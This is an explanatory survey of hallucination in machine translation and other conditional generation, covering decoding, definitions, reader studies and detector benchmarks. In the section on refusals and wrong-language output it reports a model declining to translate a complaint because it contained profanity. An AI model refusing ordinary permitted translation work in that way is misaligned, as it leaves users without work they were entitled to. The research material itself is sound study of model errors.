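# Hallucination in conditional text generation: when a model's output departs from its input, and how this is measured

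## How does a model write text from an input, and why can fluent output be wrong?

Conditional text generation is the automatic writing of text from a given input. A translation system produces an English sentence from a German one, a summariser a paragraph from a long article, a speech recogniser a transcript from a recording, and a captioner a description from a photograph. In each case the input, called the source, should determine what the output says, but sometimes the output reads well and contains material with no basis in the source. Researchers usually call such material hallucination, though some reserve the word for outputs that have lost nearly all connection with the source.

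Most of the careful experiments on the problem come from machine translation, where the source fixes the content of the output more tightly than in summarising or captioning. For example, Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, gave differently trained systems a line from a film subtitle, *Schaue um dich herum* ("Look around you"), and one system produced "Take heed of your own souls".

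### Writing one word at a time

Write x for the source and y for an output. A model of conditional generation defines p(y | x), the probability of each possible output given that source. Nobody can list every English sentence, so the model builds the probability up word by word:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

For the example, this is the probability of "Look" given the German sentence, times the probability of "around" given the German sentence and "Look", and so on up to a marker that ends the sentence. The words already written are the target prefix. (In practice the units are often fragments of words, but nothing here depends on that.)

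In an encoder-decoder model, one neural network, the encoder, converts the source into a list of vectors, roughly one per word, and a second, the decoder, writes the output. The two are connected by cross-attention, in which the decoder computes a weight for every source position before each new word and uses the weights to average the source vectors. Koehn and Knowles found that these weights can differ greatly from a word-for-word alignment, in which one would expect most of the weight for "around" to fall on *um* and *herum*. The weights also always sum to one, so they are poor evidence of how much the source matters. The decoder combines the weighted average with its record of the target prefix, and the prefix can influence the next word more than the source does.

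Most large language models are decoder-only, meaning they have no separate encoder. To translate German into English, such a model receives a single sequence containing the instruction, the German sentence, and the English it has written so far, in that order. A single attention mechanism runs over all of it. The formula stays the same, with the instruction added to x, but the architecture no longer separates the source from the target prefix. Both are earlier text, and only training can teach the model to take its content from the source.

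Translation models are trained on pairs of a source text and a human translation, called the reference. *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (Wang and Sennrich, 2020) gives the standard objective, which is the sum of −log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) over every word of every reference. Training adjusts the model to make this sum smaller. Given the German sentence and the prefix "Look around", the loss shrinks as the model's probability for "you" grows. During training the prefix always comes from the reference, but in use it comes from the model and may contain mistakes. This mismatch is called exposure bias. Large language models also have an earlier, much longer stage of training on ordinary text, where the task is only to continue what came before.

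A trained model supplies probabilities, and a search procedure uses them to pick a sentence. Greedy search takes the most probable word at every step. Beam search keeps the k most probable partial outputs. With k = 2, it might keep both "Look" and "Take", extend each by every possible next word, keep the best two results, and repeat until the remaining sentences end. A wider beam tends to find outputs that are more probable under the model, but Koehn and Knowles found that translation quality improved only while the beam was narrow and fell as it widened further. The sentence the model gives the highest probability may therefore be a bad translation.

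### Scoring an output

Human judgement is slow and expensive, so developers rely on automatic scores, most of which compare the output with a reference. BLEU counts how many of the output's sequences of one to four words also occur in the reference, and it penalises outputs that are too short. Its scores usually run from 0 to 100. chrF does much the same with sequences of characters, which gives partial credit for the right word with the wrong ending. Neither uses the source. The output "Switches to paused" shares only the full stop with the reference "Look around you". "Have a look round", a perfectly good translation, shares only the full stop and one word.

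COMET is a neural network trained on human quality ratings. It scores a translation using the source, the output and a reference, so it could in principle check the output against the source. In *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) tested whether it does by keeping a good translation fixed and replacing either the source or the reference with one from an unrelated example. For German to English, the average score fell from 0.89 to 0.85 with the wrong source and to 0.43 with the wrong reference. The wrong reference lowered the score more in 99.54% of the examples they analysed. COMET in this form therefore mostly measures agreement with the reference. This will usually expose an unrelated output, since a good reference follows from the source, but a person using a translation app has no reference. The alternative in that case is quality estimation,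 which scores an output using only the source and the output itself.

These scores reflect two separate qualities. An output is fluent if it reads as natural, well-formed language, which a reader can judge from the output alone. It is faithful if it says only what the source supports. Translation researchers more often speak of adequacy, which also requires that nothing is missing. Judging faithfulness or adequacy requires comparing the output with the source. Gain and colleagues give the example "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", which leaves open whose proposal it was. A translation that says it was Mohan's may be fluent, and may even match the reference, but it still adds something the source does not say.

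Fluency and faithfulness can conflict in practice. In *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, Griebel and Underwood (2026) scored 130,486 translated paragraphs from 106 novels. They measured fluency by how closely a paragraph's grammar resembled that of untranslated prose, and faithfulness with a quality-estimation version of COMET. More fluent paragraphs tended to be less faithful, both in human translations and in those from Google Translate. For TranslateGemma, a recent language model for translation, the correlation was weaker and often not statistically significant. Literary translators may well depart from the literal wording on purpose, so a negative correlation in novels does not measure hallucination, but it does show that neither quality can be used to measure the other.

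### Two reasons for a word to be likely

A word can have a high probability because the source calls for it or because the target prefix makes it likely. Take "you" in "Look around you". After "Look around", English alone makes "you" a good guess, and *dich* makes it a better one. "Look" has no prefix in front of it, so only the German can favour it over the thousands of other ways to open an English sentence. A small rearrangement of the formula separates the two contributions:

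log p(yₜ | x, prefix) = log p(yₜ | prefix) + log [ p(yₜ | x, prefix) / p(yₜ | prefix) ]

The first term is the support from the prefix alone, and the second is what the source adds. In a made-up example, if "you" has a probability of 0.6 without the source and 0.9 with it, the source multiplies its probability by 1.5. If the probability of "Look" rises from 0.0001 to 0.5, the source multiplies it by 5,000. The training loss depends only on the sum of the two terms, so a model that predicts English well can predict a large part of every reference while using very little of the German source.

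Models vary in how much they rely on the source and how much on the text they have already generated. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured the relative contribution of each to every prediction and found that models trained on more data tended to rely more on the source.

When two possible causes could account for one effect, evidence for the first lowers the probability of the second, which statisticians call "explaining away". *Tackling Sequence to Sequence Mapping Problems with Neural Networks* (2018) applies the idea to generation: neural models tend to depend too heavily on a highly predictive prefix and neglect the input, which in translation yields fluent sentences that fail to convey the source. *The Neural Noisy Channel* (Yu, Blunsom and colleagues, 2016) had proposed addressing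 this with Bayes' rule, by which p(y | x) is proportional to p(x | y) × p(y). In German-to-English translation, p(y) measures how plausible the output is as English, and p(x | y) measures how well it accounts for the German. "Switches to paused" might have a high p(y) in a software manual, but its p(x | y) would be very low because *Schaue um dich herum* is such an unlikely German counterpart. An exact p(y | x) already contains both factors, so the formula doesn't make hallucination inevitable. The problem is that a network learns an approximation, which may model English well without capturing how the output should depend on the source.

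Wang and Sennrich measured something close to this in a German–English model trained only on medical text. They gave it German sentences from other fields and recorded the probability it assigned, at each position, to two fixed English sentences, the correct reference and a random medical sentence of the same length. The reference was clearly more probable only for the first few words. After that, the random sentence was about as probable, word for word. So given the source *Schaue um dich herum* ("Look around you"), once a medical opening is in place, the model is almost as likely to continue the medical sentence as it is to follow "Look" with "around you". On medical sources, the later positions showed a similar pattern, but the reference was so much more probable at the start that the model was unlikely to begin the wrong sentence.

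### From broken text to smooth text

Earlier translation systems failed differently. Phrase-based statistical systems, the standard technology until the mid-2010s, built a translation from a stored table of phrase pairs and tracked which source words they had covered. They typically copied words missing from the table into the output unchanged. The resulting text was often clumsy, which warned readers that the translation might be wrong.

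Koehn and Knowles compared neural and statistical translation systems on out-of-domain input, meaning input of a kind that was rare or absent in training. They trained one system of each type on each of five German–English collections (law, medicine, IT, the Koran and film subtitles), and another pair on all five together. On text from their own field, the two types scored about equally. On text from other fields, the neural systems did worse in almost every case. For example, on legal text, the systems trained on medical text reached BLEU scores of 3.9 (neural) and 10.2 (statistical).

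| Training text | Neural system | Statistical system |
|---|---|---|
| Subtitles | Look around you. | Look around you. |
| All five collections | Look around you. | Look around you. |
| Koran | Take heed of your own souls. | And you see. |
| IT | Switches to paused. | To Schaue by itself. |
| Medicine | EMEA / MB / 049 / 01-EN-Final Work progamme for 2002 | Schaue by dich around. |
| Law | Sughum gravecorn. | In order to implement dich Schaue. |

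Three of the four neural failures look like real training text: a verse of scripture, a status message and a document header from the European Medicines Agency. Three of the four statistical failures still contain German words. There is one exception in each group, since the neural output "Sughum gravecorn" is not English and the statistical output "And you see" is.

Too little training data had a similar effect. With about 377,000 words of English–Spanish text, the neural system translated a headline about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election as a Spanish phrase about a coordinating body and self-determination. Its BLEU score was 1.6, against 16.4 for the statistical system. By 24 million words, the neural system scored higher. It could also mistranslate a single unfamiliar word in a way that was hard to notice. When a German sentence said that police had closed in on a man,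 the statistical system left the verb *einkesselte* untranslated, while the neural system wrote that police "stabbed him".

These examples do not show how often fluent output is wrong. Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019) measured a rate in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*. They trained a statistical system and a Transformer, by then the standard neural architecture, on medical text only. One author then rated 100 sentences per field without knowing which system had produced them, with human references mixed in as a control. The annotator read only the English to judge fluency, and read it beside the German to judge adequacy. They counted outputs that were at least partly fluent but inadequate, and called these hallucinations. One hallucination rendered advice to be subtle as a sentence about patients with renal impairment.

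On medical text, such outputs made up 2% of the neural translations and 1% of the statistical ones. On the other four fields, the averages were 35% and 4%. The rate for the reference translations was 2% throughout, which indicates roughly how noisy the ratings were. Relying on a single annotator is a weakness, but Wang and Sennrich later had two other people rate comparable neural systems and found rates of 33 to 35%. Average BLEU on the four unfamiliar fields was 11.8 for the statistical system and 11.7 for the neural one. A developer who saw only that score would have judged the systems equally bad and missed that the neural system's errors were harder for users to notice.

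Müller and colleagues attribute the difference to the design of the two systems. A neural translation model is essentially a language model of English with a representation of the source attached. Unlike the older systems, it has no mechanism to ensure that it translates the whole source. If the representation is unlike anything from training, the model can write as if there were no source. The experiment was deliberately harsh because it trained the models on only one narrow field. When the researchers trained a neural system on all five fields, its average BLEU on the four non-medical test sets rose from 11.7 to 35.4. The percentages describe small models from the late 2010s, tested far outside their training field, and current systems learn from much broader text.

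### What readers notice

The harm a fluent error does depends partly on whether anyone notices it. The GDELT Project's *Experiments With Machine Translation*, an undated blog post, describes an open translation system that was given a sentence about the UN human rights office in Colombia, once in Azerbaijani and once in Marathi. The Azerbaijani version came out as a jumble involving Braille and "a dimension", which most readers would distrust at once, but the Marathi version came out as a grammatical sentence about children and Jehovah's Witnesses in the United States.

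Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, tested how 89 participants reacted to translation errors. Everyone read five machine translations of news, each followed by a human translation of the same passage. All the machine translations were good except the fourth, which was good for the control group, disfluent for the second group, and fluent but misleading for the third. Average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after the disfluent translation and recovered with the next good one. After the misleading translation, trust fell by 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change in the control group, even though readers had by then seen the human translation. The pilot had only one example of each error, and Martindale and Carpuat did not check whether readers understood the human translation well enough to realise that the machine translation had misled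 them. The disfluent passage was also fairly inadequate, so the study does not completely isolate the effect of fluency.

A larger study, *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), examined how readers' knowledge of the source language affects whether they notice translation errors. It recruited 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. Each visitor saw short Spanish messages with English translations, rated the translations, and picked the photograph that matched the message. One message said that the writer had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, but the English translation had "Write letters". Visitors with good Spanish noticed every type of error. Those with some Spanish noticed disfluent translations but not unfaithful ones. Those with none noticed neither, which surprised the researchers because native English speakers had picked out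 the disfluent sentences in an earlier check. Only 63 visitors had no Spanish, so the study could have missed a modest effect. People with little or no Spanish also chose the wrong photograph more often when the error was misleading, and the type of error did not significantly affect their confidence.

People may not learn to spot fluent errors with practice. In Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Users’ Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, 45 people answered 16 questions based on English translations of French speech, and could use points to have doubtful sentences retranslated. Participants with intermediate or fluent French got better at choosing which sentences to send back, but the 13 with only basic French did not. Unnatural or incomplete wording was among the cues that people learned to use most readily, and fluent hallucinations lack it.

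Even readers who can see and read the source may be unable to check an output against it. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 306 people an English source beside an English output presented as the result of translating it into Chinese and back. One version was an easy paraphrase by a language model, and the other restored content that the paraphrase had dropped. For simple stories, readers rated the more faithful version 0.58 points higher on a seven-point scale. For passages from Marcus Aurelius, the difference was only 0.02, although the faithful version kept far more of the original's vocabulary. The comparison is limited because ratings for the two versions were collected in separate periods, and a single question about overall quality doesn't show what readers were weighing. Still, readers who find the source difficult are apparently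 less able to use it to check the output.

All of these studies used partial errors in texts that otherwise made sense, and none tested fully detached output. Such output might be easier to catch, because "Switches to paused" would look odd in the middle of a film even to a viewer who knows no German.

In other cases, the sender understands the source but not the output. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked 73 English speakers who knew little Spanish whether Spanish translations of Covid-19 guidance were safe to pass on to a neighbour. They were generally better at approving good translations than at stopping bad ones. Highlighting suspect Spanish words did not significantly improve their decisions. Two other aids did: a translation of the Spanish back into English, and a table of questions with answers drawn from the original and from the back-translation.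 Both let people compare two texts they could read. A translation back into English would not help the neighbour, who has only the Spanish text, and Ki and colleagues leave studying that reader to future work.

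## When is a wrong output a hallucination and not just a mistake?

Among the neural mistranslations that Koehn and Knowles collected, "Take heed of your own souls" has almost nothing to do with its source, *Schaue um dich herum*, while the sentence in which police "stabbed him" gets only one unfamiliar verb wrong. Researchers would generally call the first a hallucination. Whether the second counts depends on which of at least four definitions they use.

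### A sudden change in the output

In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues used "hallucination" for translations "completely untethered from the source material". For their experiments, they defined it as a vastly different, inadequate translation that appears when the source is slightly altered.

In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) give a precise test. The model first translates a sentence unchanged. If the translation scores above 0.09 against the reference on an adjusted form of BLEU (here on a scale from 0 to 1), the researchers add one common word to the start of the source sentence and have the model translate it again. They record a hallucination if the new translation scores below 0.01 against the first, which means the two share almost no wording.

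This definition detects instability, which is different from neglect of the source. It applies to a pair of outputs, so nobody can use it to judge a single translation without access to the model. It excludes any sentence that the model mistranslates badly from the start. A model that wrote the same English sentence for every German input would never hallucinate under this definition, because its output would never change.

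### Detachment

Raunak and colleagues also define natural hallucinations, which are severely inadequate translations of unaltered sentences, because most users never see what a model would have written for a slightly different input. They distinguish two types. A detached hallucination is fluent but completely inadequate. For example, one of their models translated a German sentence about the need for rigorous checks as a declaration that "blood alone moves the wheel of history". An oscillatory hallucination repeats itself, as when a sentence about a factory reaching 30 million pizzas became a loop about what "the us" had been in the past two decades. They left out overly short outputs and copies of the source, both of which Agarwal and colleagues had counted.

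*Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) added degrees of detachment from the source. One German source sentence was an invitation to guests to go up to their rooms, open the windows and marvel at the view. The model's output, "The staff were very friendly and helpful", is fully detached. Another source sentence was a complaint that bus and underground tickets were too expensive, especially in Stockholm. The model wrote about a hotel in the centre of Stockholm, which is only strongly detached because it keeps the city.

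Guerreiro and colleagues do not count omissions or mistranslated names as hallucinations, even though a wrong name can be a serious error in a commercial system. They reason that a wrong name shows a failed attempt to translate part of the source, so the output is not detached from it. They also offer some evidence that hallucinations are a distinct kind of error. When they ran a range of automatic detectors over their translations, most hallucinations triggered several detectors, while most other errors triggered only one. This fits their view, but it would also happen if hallucinations were worse errors of the same kind, since a worse translation is likely to look suspicious in more ways.

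Human readers recognise extreme cases more easily than intermediate ones. Guerreiro and colleagues measured how well two professional translators agreed when labelling the same 400 translations. Kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.89 for full detachment and 0.86 for oscillation, but only 0.45 for strong detachment.

Some of the labels are also open to dispute. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, reused the collection's hallucinations to test detectors for a translation company. They found that one was the output "Brussels" for a German phrase meaning that something was recorded in Brussels in June. This output leaves out most of the source and adds nothing, so by the collection's rules it should be labelled an omission.

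### Support

Summarisation research uses a different definition, which does not require detachment. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) says a summary contains a hallucination if any part of it, even a single word, is not supported by the document. Paraphrases and legitimate inferences do not count as hallucinations.

Maynez et al. (2020) divide hallucinations by where the material comes from. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents information in the document, and an extrinsic one adds information that is not in it. In one of their examples, the article reports that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and would probably face Labour's Sadiq Khan. One system's summary began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which is intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan and the office but does not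 say that he had held it. Another system wrote about "Nigel Goldsmith", which is extrinsic because no Nigel appears in the article.

The two terms have since shifted in meaning. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) treats as standard the definitions in which an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one is something the source can neither confirm nor refute. These definitions depend on the output's logical relation to the source, and they sometimes reverse the earlier classification. "Nigel" contradicts an article that calls the man Zac, so it changes from extrinsic to intrinsic. A third system described Goldsmith as a "former London mayoral candidate". Maynez and colleagues class that as intrinsic because it recombines the article's own terms, but under the newer definitions it looks extrinsic, because the article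 does not settle whether it is true. Counts of the two kinds are therefore comparable only between studies that define them the same way.

Zhou, Neubig and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation*, applied the idea to translation, labelling each word of the output as hallucinated or not. If the source says that Mike goes to the bookshop and the translation says that Jerry happily goes, both "Jerry" (a substitution) and "happily" (an insertion) are hallucinations. They don't count an omission as a hallucination unless it makes the remaining text misrepresent the source. For example, if the model drops "not" from "This is not a great book", they label the entire remaining sentence as hallucinated.

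In Zhou and colleagues' study, three bilingual annotators worked on Chinese patents and Covid-19 texts. Their agreement on individual words reached a kappa of only 0.54 to 0.58, compared with 0.79 or more for the summaries of Maynez and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the technical language of the patents and the difficulty of telling a hallucination from a bad translation. The second difficulty comes from the definition. If a hallucination is anything that the source does not entail, then nearly every mistranslation that changes the meaning is one, including "stabbed him", and annotators have no rule for telling the two apart.

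### Refusals, comments and the wrong language

Language models fail at translation in ways that older systems did not, and some researchers have broadened the term "hallucination" to cover these failures. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Translation Switch*, apply it to every translation that is unfaithful to the source, including output in an unexpected language, empty output and refusals to translate. Vasileva and Sim prefer the broader term "overgeneration" and keep "confabulation" for invented content. Their examples include a model that declined to translate a complaint about a computer file because it contained "strong profanity". Another model, asked to translate only "1/3" into Japanese, replied that a fraction needs no translation but also gave one.

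Wrong-language and empty outputs have little in common with the friendly staff example, because they depart from the instruction and not from the source. If a user asks for Chinese and gets accurate French, the French may still match the source's meaning, and an empty output contains no unsupported claims. This difference matters when interpreting a drop in the hallucination rate. Wu and colleagues found features inside a small language model that seem to control whether it starts translating at all, and amplifying one of them nearly halved its hallucination rate from English into Chinese. That figure alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from more faithful translations and how much came from the model now attempting the task.

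Vasileva and Sim add a category for "minimally detached" output, in which a couple of plausible words have no counterpart in the source. One English sentence referred to the threat from "its nuclear and ballistic missile program", and the Dutch translation specified that the programme was North Korea's. In another case, a view of the sea became a breathtaking view of the sea.

Good human translators add words too. They may write out an abbreviation or spell out something that foreign readers would miss, a practice known as explicitation. Vasileva and Sim approve of an Italian translation that turned "Al's was around the corner" into "Al's shop was around the corner", and another that expanded "DOJ" into the Italian for Department of Justice. They could not decide whether a translation was acceptable when it added that people keeping their fingers crossed were "hoping".

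### Seven hard cases

The table applies the four definitions to seven outputs. For the column on sudden change, suppose the model translated the sentence acceptably until someone added a word to it.

| Output | Sudden change | Detachment | Support | Wider uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The staff were very friendly and helpful" for a sentence about opening windows | Yes | Yes, fully detached | Yes | Yes |
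| "Jerry" where the source has "Mike" | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A clause of the source is missing | Only if hardly anything is left | No | Only if the rest now misrepresents the source | Unclear, though empty output counts |
| The correct year, "2016", added to a report of an election | No | No | Yes, but some researchers accept it | Yes, on a literal reading |
| "North Korea's" added before a missile programme | No | No, unless two words are enough | Yes | Yes |
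| A refusal to translate profanity | Yes | Unclear, since it is hardly a translation | Unclear, since it makes no claim about the source's subject | Yes |
| "Al's" becomes "Al's shop" | No | No | Depends on what the surrounding text implies | No, this is good practice |

All four definitions clearly agree only on the friendly staff example. Support is a practical basic definition because it applies to a single output or even a single word, requires no access to the model, and covers fully detached translations as the extreme case in which nothing has support. However, it does not distinguish a wrong name from a wholly invented sentence. A sensible compromise is to call any unsupported content a hallucination and to use "detached" for output that has lost most or all of its connection with the source.

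### Unsupported output and ignored input

Support and detachment, as annotators apply them, are relations between two texts. A bilingual reader can check them with the source and the translation side by side, knowing nothing about the system that produced the translation. Ignoring the input is a fact about how the model computed its output. It means that the source had little influence on the choice of words, and finding that out requires an experiment on the model, such as changing the source and watching what happens to the probabilities. In the earlier notation, a model ignores its source at word t to the extent that

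p(yₜ | x, prefix) ≈ p(yₜ | x′, prefix)

for other sources x′ that ought to lead to a different word. No such probability enters into the question of whether x supports what y says.

Adding unsupported content and ignoring part of the source can each occur without the other. Raunak and Menezes (2022), in *Finding Memo*, looked for translations that an English–German model had memorised from its training data. They counted a sentence as memorised if the model reproduced the training translation exactly after receiving no more than the first three-quarters of the source. This was true of 520 of the 208,242 sentences they checked. One was "Why study in Peru? Spanish Courses", which the model translated as *Warum in Peru studieren?* ("Why study in Peru?"). It gave the same translation when the source ended in "University Courses", "Short Courses" or "Summer Courses", so the type of course had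 no effect on the output. All four sources support everything in the German, so if a hallucination must contain unsupported content, this error is only an omission.

The Peru example was not an isolated case. When Raunak and Menezes replaced a single word near the end of a memorised source with another that fitted the context, the translation stayed exactly the same about 52% of the time. When they replaced the first word, it stayed the same only 8% of the time, so the translation still depended heavily on how the sentence began. The model could often be made to translate the part it had ignored. It left "of Italy" out of its translation of "Victor Emmanuel II of Italy", but included it when they added an exclamation mark before the name.

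The North Korean missiles are an example of the reverse. The rest of the Dutch sentence follows the English so closely that the model could hardly have produced it without using the source. Even the unsupported words probably depend on the source, because its mention of a nuclear and ballistic missile programme that threatens world peace brings North Korea to mind. Making the model rely more heavily on the source would not obviously prevent this kind of error, though it might well prevent the one about the friendly staff.

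Researchers often conflate output that the source doesn't support with output from a model that ignored the source. Maynez and colleagues describe extrinsic hallucinations as output that ignores the source "altogether", yet one of their examples is the year 2016 in a sentence otherwise about the right election. The same year appears in the reference summary, which a journalist wrote to introduce that article. The word "detached" can cause the same confusion, because it could describe either the translation or the model. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that professional translators judged the flagged outputs to be detached from the source, but that the study did not test whether the model was detached from the source when it generated them.

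The model produced the same sentence about friendly, helpful staff for three different sources: one about hotel windows, one about mobile phones that can do everything except the laundry and the vacuuming, and one describing a two-person camper van, for which it added a sentence about a clean room. This was already some indirect evidence of hallucination, because an output that stays the same across such different sources cannot depend much on what distinguishes them.

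Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, then ran a direct test on the same model and translations. For each output, they estimated how much of the prediction came from the source rather than the target prefix, and averaged this source contribution over all the words. Fully detached translations had a clearly low source contribution, which matched the readers' judgement. Strongly detached translations split into two groups, one resembling the fully detached cases and the other resembling ordinary errors. Ordinary errors had much the same source contribution as correct translations. The result comes from one small German–English model, and an average over a whole sentence can hide a few words that the model wrote without regard to the source. Still, the result suggests that readers can infer that the model neglected the source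 when a translation is completely unrelated to it, but not when the translation is partly unrelated or contains a simple mistake.

### Faithful to the source or true of the world

Whether an output agrees with its source is a separate question from whether it is true. If a German text claims that Sydney is the capital of Australia, an English translation that says Sydney is faithful but false. Changing Sydney to Canberra would make the translation true but no longer faithful. Ji and colleagues follow Maynez and colleagues in using "faithfulness" for agreement with the source and "factuality" for agreement with the facts. They warn that other authors treat the source as the fact, which makes the two words interchangeable.

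How much a true addition matters depends on the task. Maynez and colleagues call information that is correct but absent from the document a factual hallucination, and they accept it when it improves the summary, though they acknowledge that the field has no consensus on this. People often draw on background knowledge when they write summaries, and a reader may be glad to learn which year's election an article is about. The case for tolerance is weaker in practice, however, because over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their study were false.

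There is less reason to tolerate additions in translation, because readers usually want to know what somebody else said, errors included. The missile programme may really have been North Korea's, but the Dutch version names a country that the English sentence did not, which Vasileva and Sim point out could be politically insensitive. An addition like "Al's shop" is easier to defend, since it makes explicit what the original already conveyed to its own readers.

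### Can one definition cover everything?

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), first circulated in December 2025, tries to bring all these uses together. It starts with an example in which a passage says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, but a model asked where he lives replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general knowledge questions might not, because it is true.

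They solve this by making the standard of truth explicit. The evaluator first specifies a reference world, such as a document, a database or the state of a web page, then which part of it the model is given, and a policy for resolving conflicts, for example that the document overrides general knowledge. Each claim in the output is then true, false or unknown, and the output contains a hallucination if and only if at least one claim is false. Faithfulness and factuality correspond to different choices of these specifications, and the disagreement about Holmes is about which choice to make.

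The scheme handles several of the hard cases well. A wrong name counts as a hallucination because it is false according to the source. A refusal does not count because it makes no false claim about the source, and Liu and colleagues have a separate category for failures to follow instructions. The scheme has trouble with claims whose truth value is "unknown". A sentence about windows and a view does not imply that the staff were unfriendly, so if the source is the only standard of truth, their friendliness is unknown and the scheme excludes the clearest hallucination in the table. It excludes "Happily" and "North Korea's" for the same reason. Liu and colleagues present their unified definition as subsuming the earlier ones, but it classifies the wrong name and the friendly staff the opposite way from Guerreiro and colleagues.

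There are two possible repairs. An evaluator could stipulate that the source is complete, so that whatever it does not state is false. Liu and colleagues call the article in their company earnings example a complete description of events. But a strict version of this rule would also make "2016" false, and they do not apply one throughout. In another example, they classify an invented population for the fictional country of Freedonia as unknown. Alternatively, the evaluator could treat every sentence of a translation as an implicit claim that the source says the same thing, which amounts to restating the support definition. This works because "The source says that the staff were friendly" is plainly false, and the framework permits it because the evaluator decides how to extract claims.

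The proposal also conflates what an output says with what happened inside the model. Its formal definition concerns only the claims in the text, but Liu and colleagues describe hallucination as inaccurate internal world modelling and reserve the term for errors that reflect incorrect beliefs. They concede that a model with an excellent internal picture of the world could still hallucinate by making overconfident statements from partial information. If so, a false claim does not by itself show that the internal picture was wrong, just as an unsupported translation does not by itself show that the model ignored its source.

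The framework's most useful requirement is that evaluators state what counts as the source. An annotator who sees one sentence at a time would count "Al's shop" and "North Korea's" as additions, but both are fully supported if the source includes earlier paragraphs that describe Al behind his counter and name the country whose missiles are under discussion.

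## Which signals tell a hallucinated translation from a good one?

Bilingual readers can compare a few thousand translations with their sources, but translation systems produce far more text than anyone can check. Developers therefore want a detector, a procedure that scores each translation and flags those with the worst scores. In most uses, it has to work without a reference, which is a human translation of the same source.

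By 2022 researchers had proposed many detectors but had mostly tested them in conditions that make hallucinations common, such as altered source sentences, noisy training data or text from an unfamiliar field. Guerreiro and colleagues wanted to know which detectors find hallucinations that occur naturally. Later studies tested new detectors on their collection of translations. As a result, much of what researchers know about detection comes from one German–English model.

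### 294 hallucinations in 1.3 million sentences

Guerreiro and colleagues used a Transformer with about 77 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They trained it on two thirds of a public collection of 5.8 million German–English sentence pairs and held back the rest. From the held-out third, they removed pairs that an automatic filter rated as poor translations, because a bad reference can make a good output look wrong. The model then translated all of the remaining sentences, about 1.3 million, which were of the same general kind as the training text.

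To find hallucinations among so many translations, they used ten detectors to choose what the annotators would read. For each detector they took the 250 translations with the worst scores and another 250 at random from roughly the worst 5,000, or 0.4% of the total. Some detectors flagged fewer than that, and many translations came up more than once, so the final collection had 3,415. The annotators, two professional translators, judged 2,048 to be correct, 1,073 to contain less severe errors, and 294 to be hallucinations, of which 118 were fully detached, 90 strongly detached and 86 oscillatory.

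The 294 hallucinations make up 9% of the collection, which contains only translations that at least one detector had flagged as suspicious. They make up about 0.02% of all 1.3 million translations, but this is a minimum because nobody read the rest. The detectors were also unreliable as a group, since 60% of the translations they flagged were correct.

Guerreiro and colleagues compared detectors by setting each one's threshold to flag about 0.4% of the held-out sentences and checking which hallucinations it caught. Dale and colleagues later scored several of the same detectors with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on a threshold. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen hallucination as more suspicious than a randomly chosen translation of any other kind. As a percentage, random guessing scores 50 and a perfect detector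 scores 100. Dale and colleagues count 323 hallucinations in the collection and 29 fewer ordinary errors, so their scores differ slightly from those in other studies.

### Detectors that judge quality

Hallucinations are bad translations, so one way to find them is to look for very low quality scores. Earlier researchers counted an output as hallucinated if its chrF score, which measures shared character sequences, was below 1% of the maximum. On the 1.3 million held-out sentences, this rule flagged two translations. The threshold is too strict for ordinary text because almost any two English sentences share some character sequences. For example, "The staff were very friendly and helpful" shares the word "and" with the reference about opening the windows and savouring the view. chrF is more useful for ranking translations than for flagging them with a fixed threshold, and Dale and colleagues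 report an AUROC of 75.4 for this ranking.

The neural metric COMET flagged more hallucinations than any other detector in the original comparison, with an AUROC of 83.4. Guerreiro and colleagues treated it as a benchmark for the other detectors rather than a practical option because it needs a reference translation.

COMET-QE is a related model that estimates translation quality without a reference. Most of the translations it flagged were wrong, but few were hallucinations, even though other researchers had found it almost as good as COMET at judging ordinary translations. It missed almost all the fully detached outputs, which are the easiest for a bilingual reader to recognise. Its AUROC is 70.2 for all hallucinations and 66.1 for fully detached ones. It did well on oscillatory hallucinations, where it matched COMET.

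The failure also affects any procedure that uses quality estimation to confirm what another detector has flagged. Raunak and colleagues had combined signals in this way to avoid flagging good translations. Guerreiro and colleagues took the hallucinations that low model confidence had flagged and kept only those that COMET-QE also rated badly, which discarded nearly 80% of the hallucinations.

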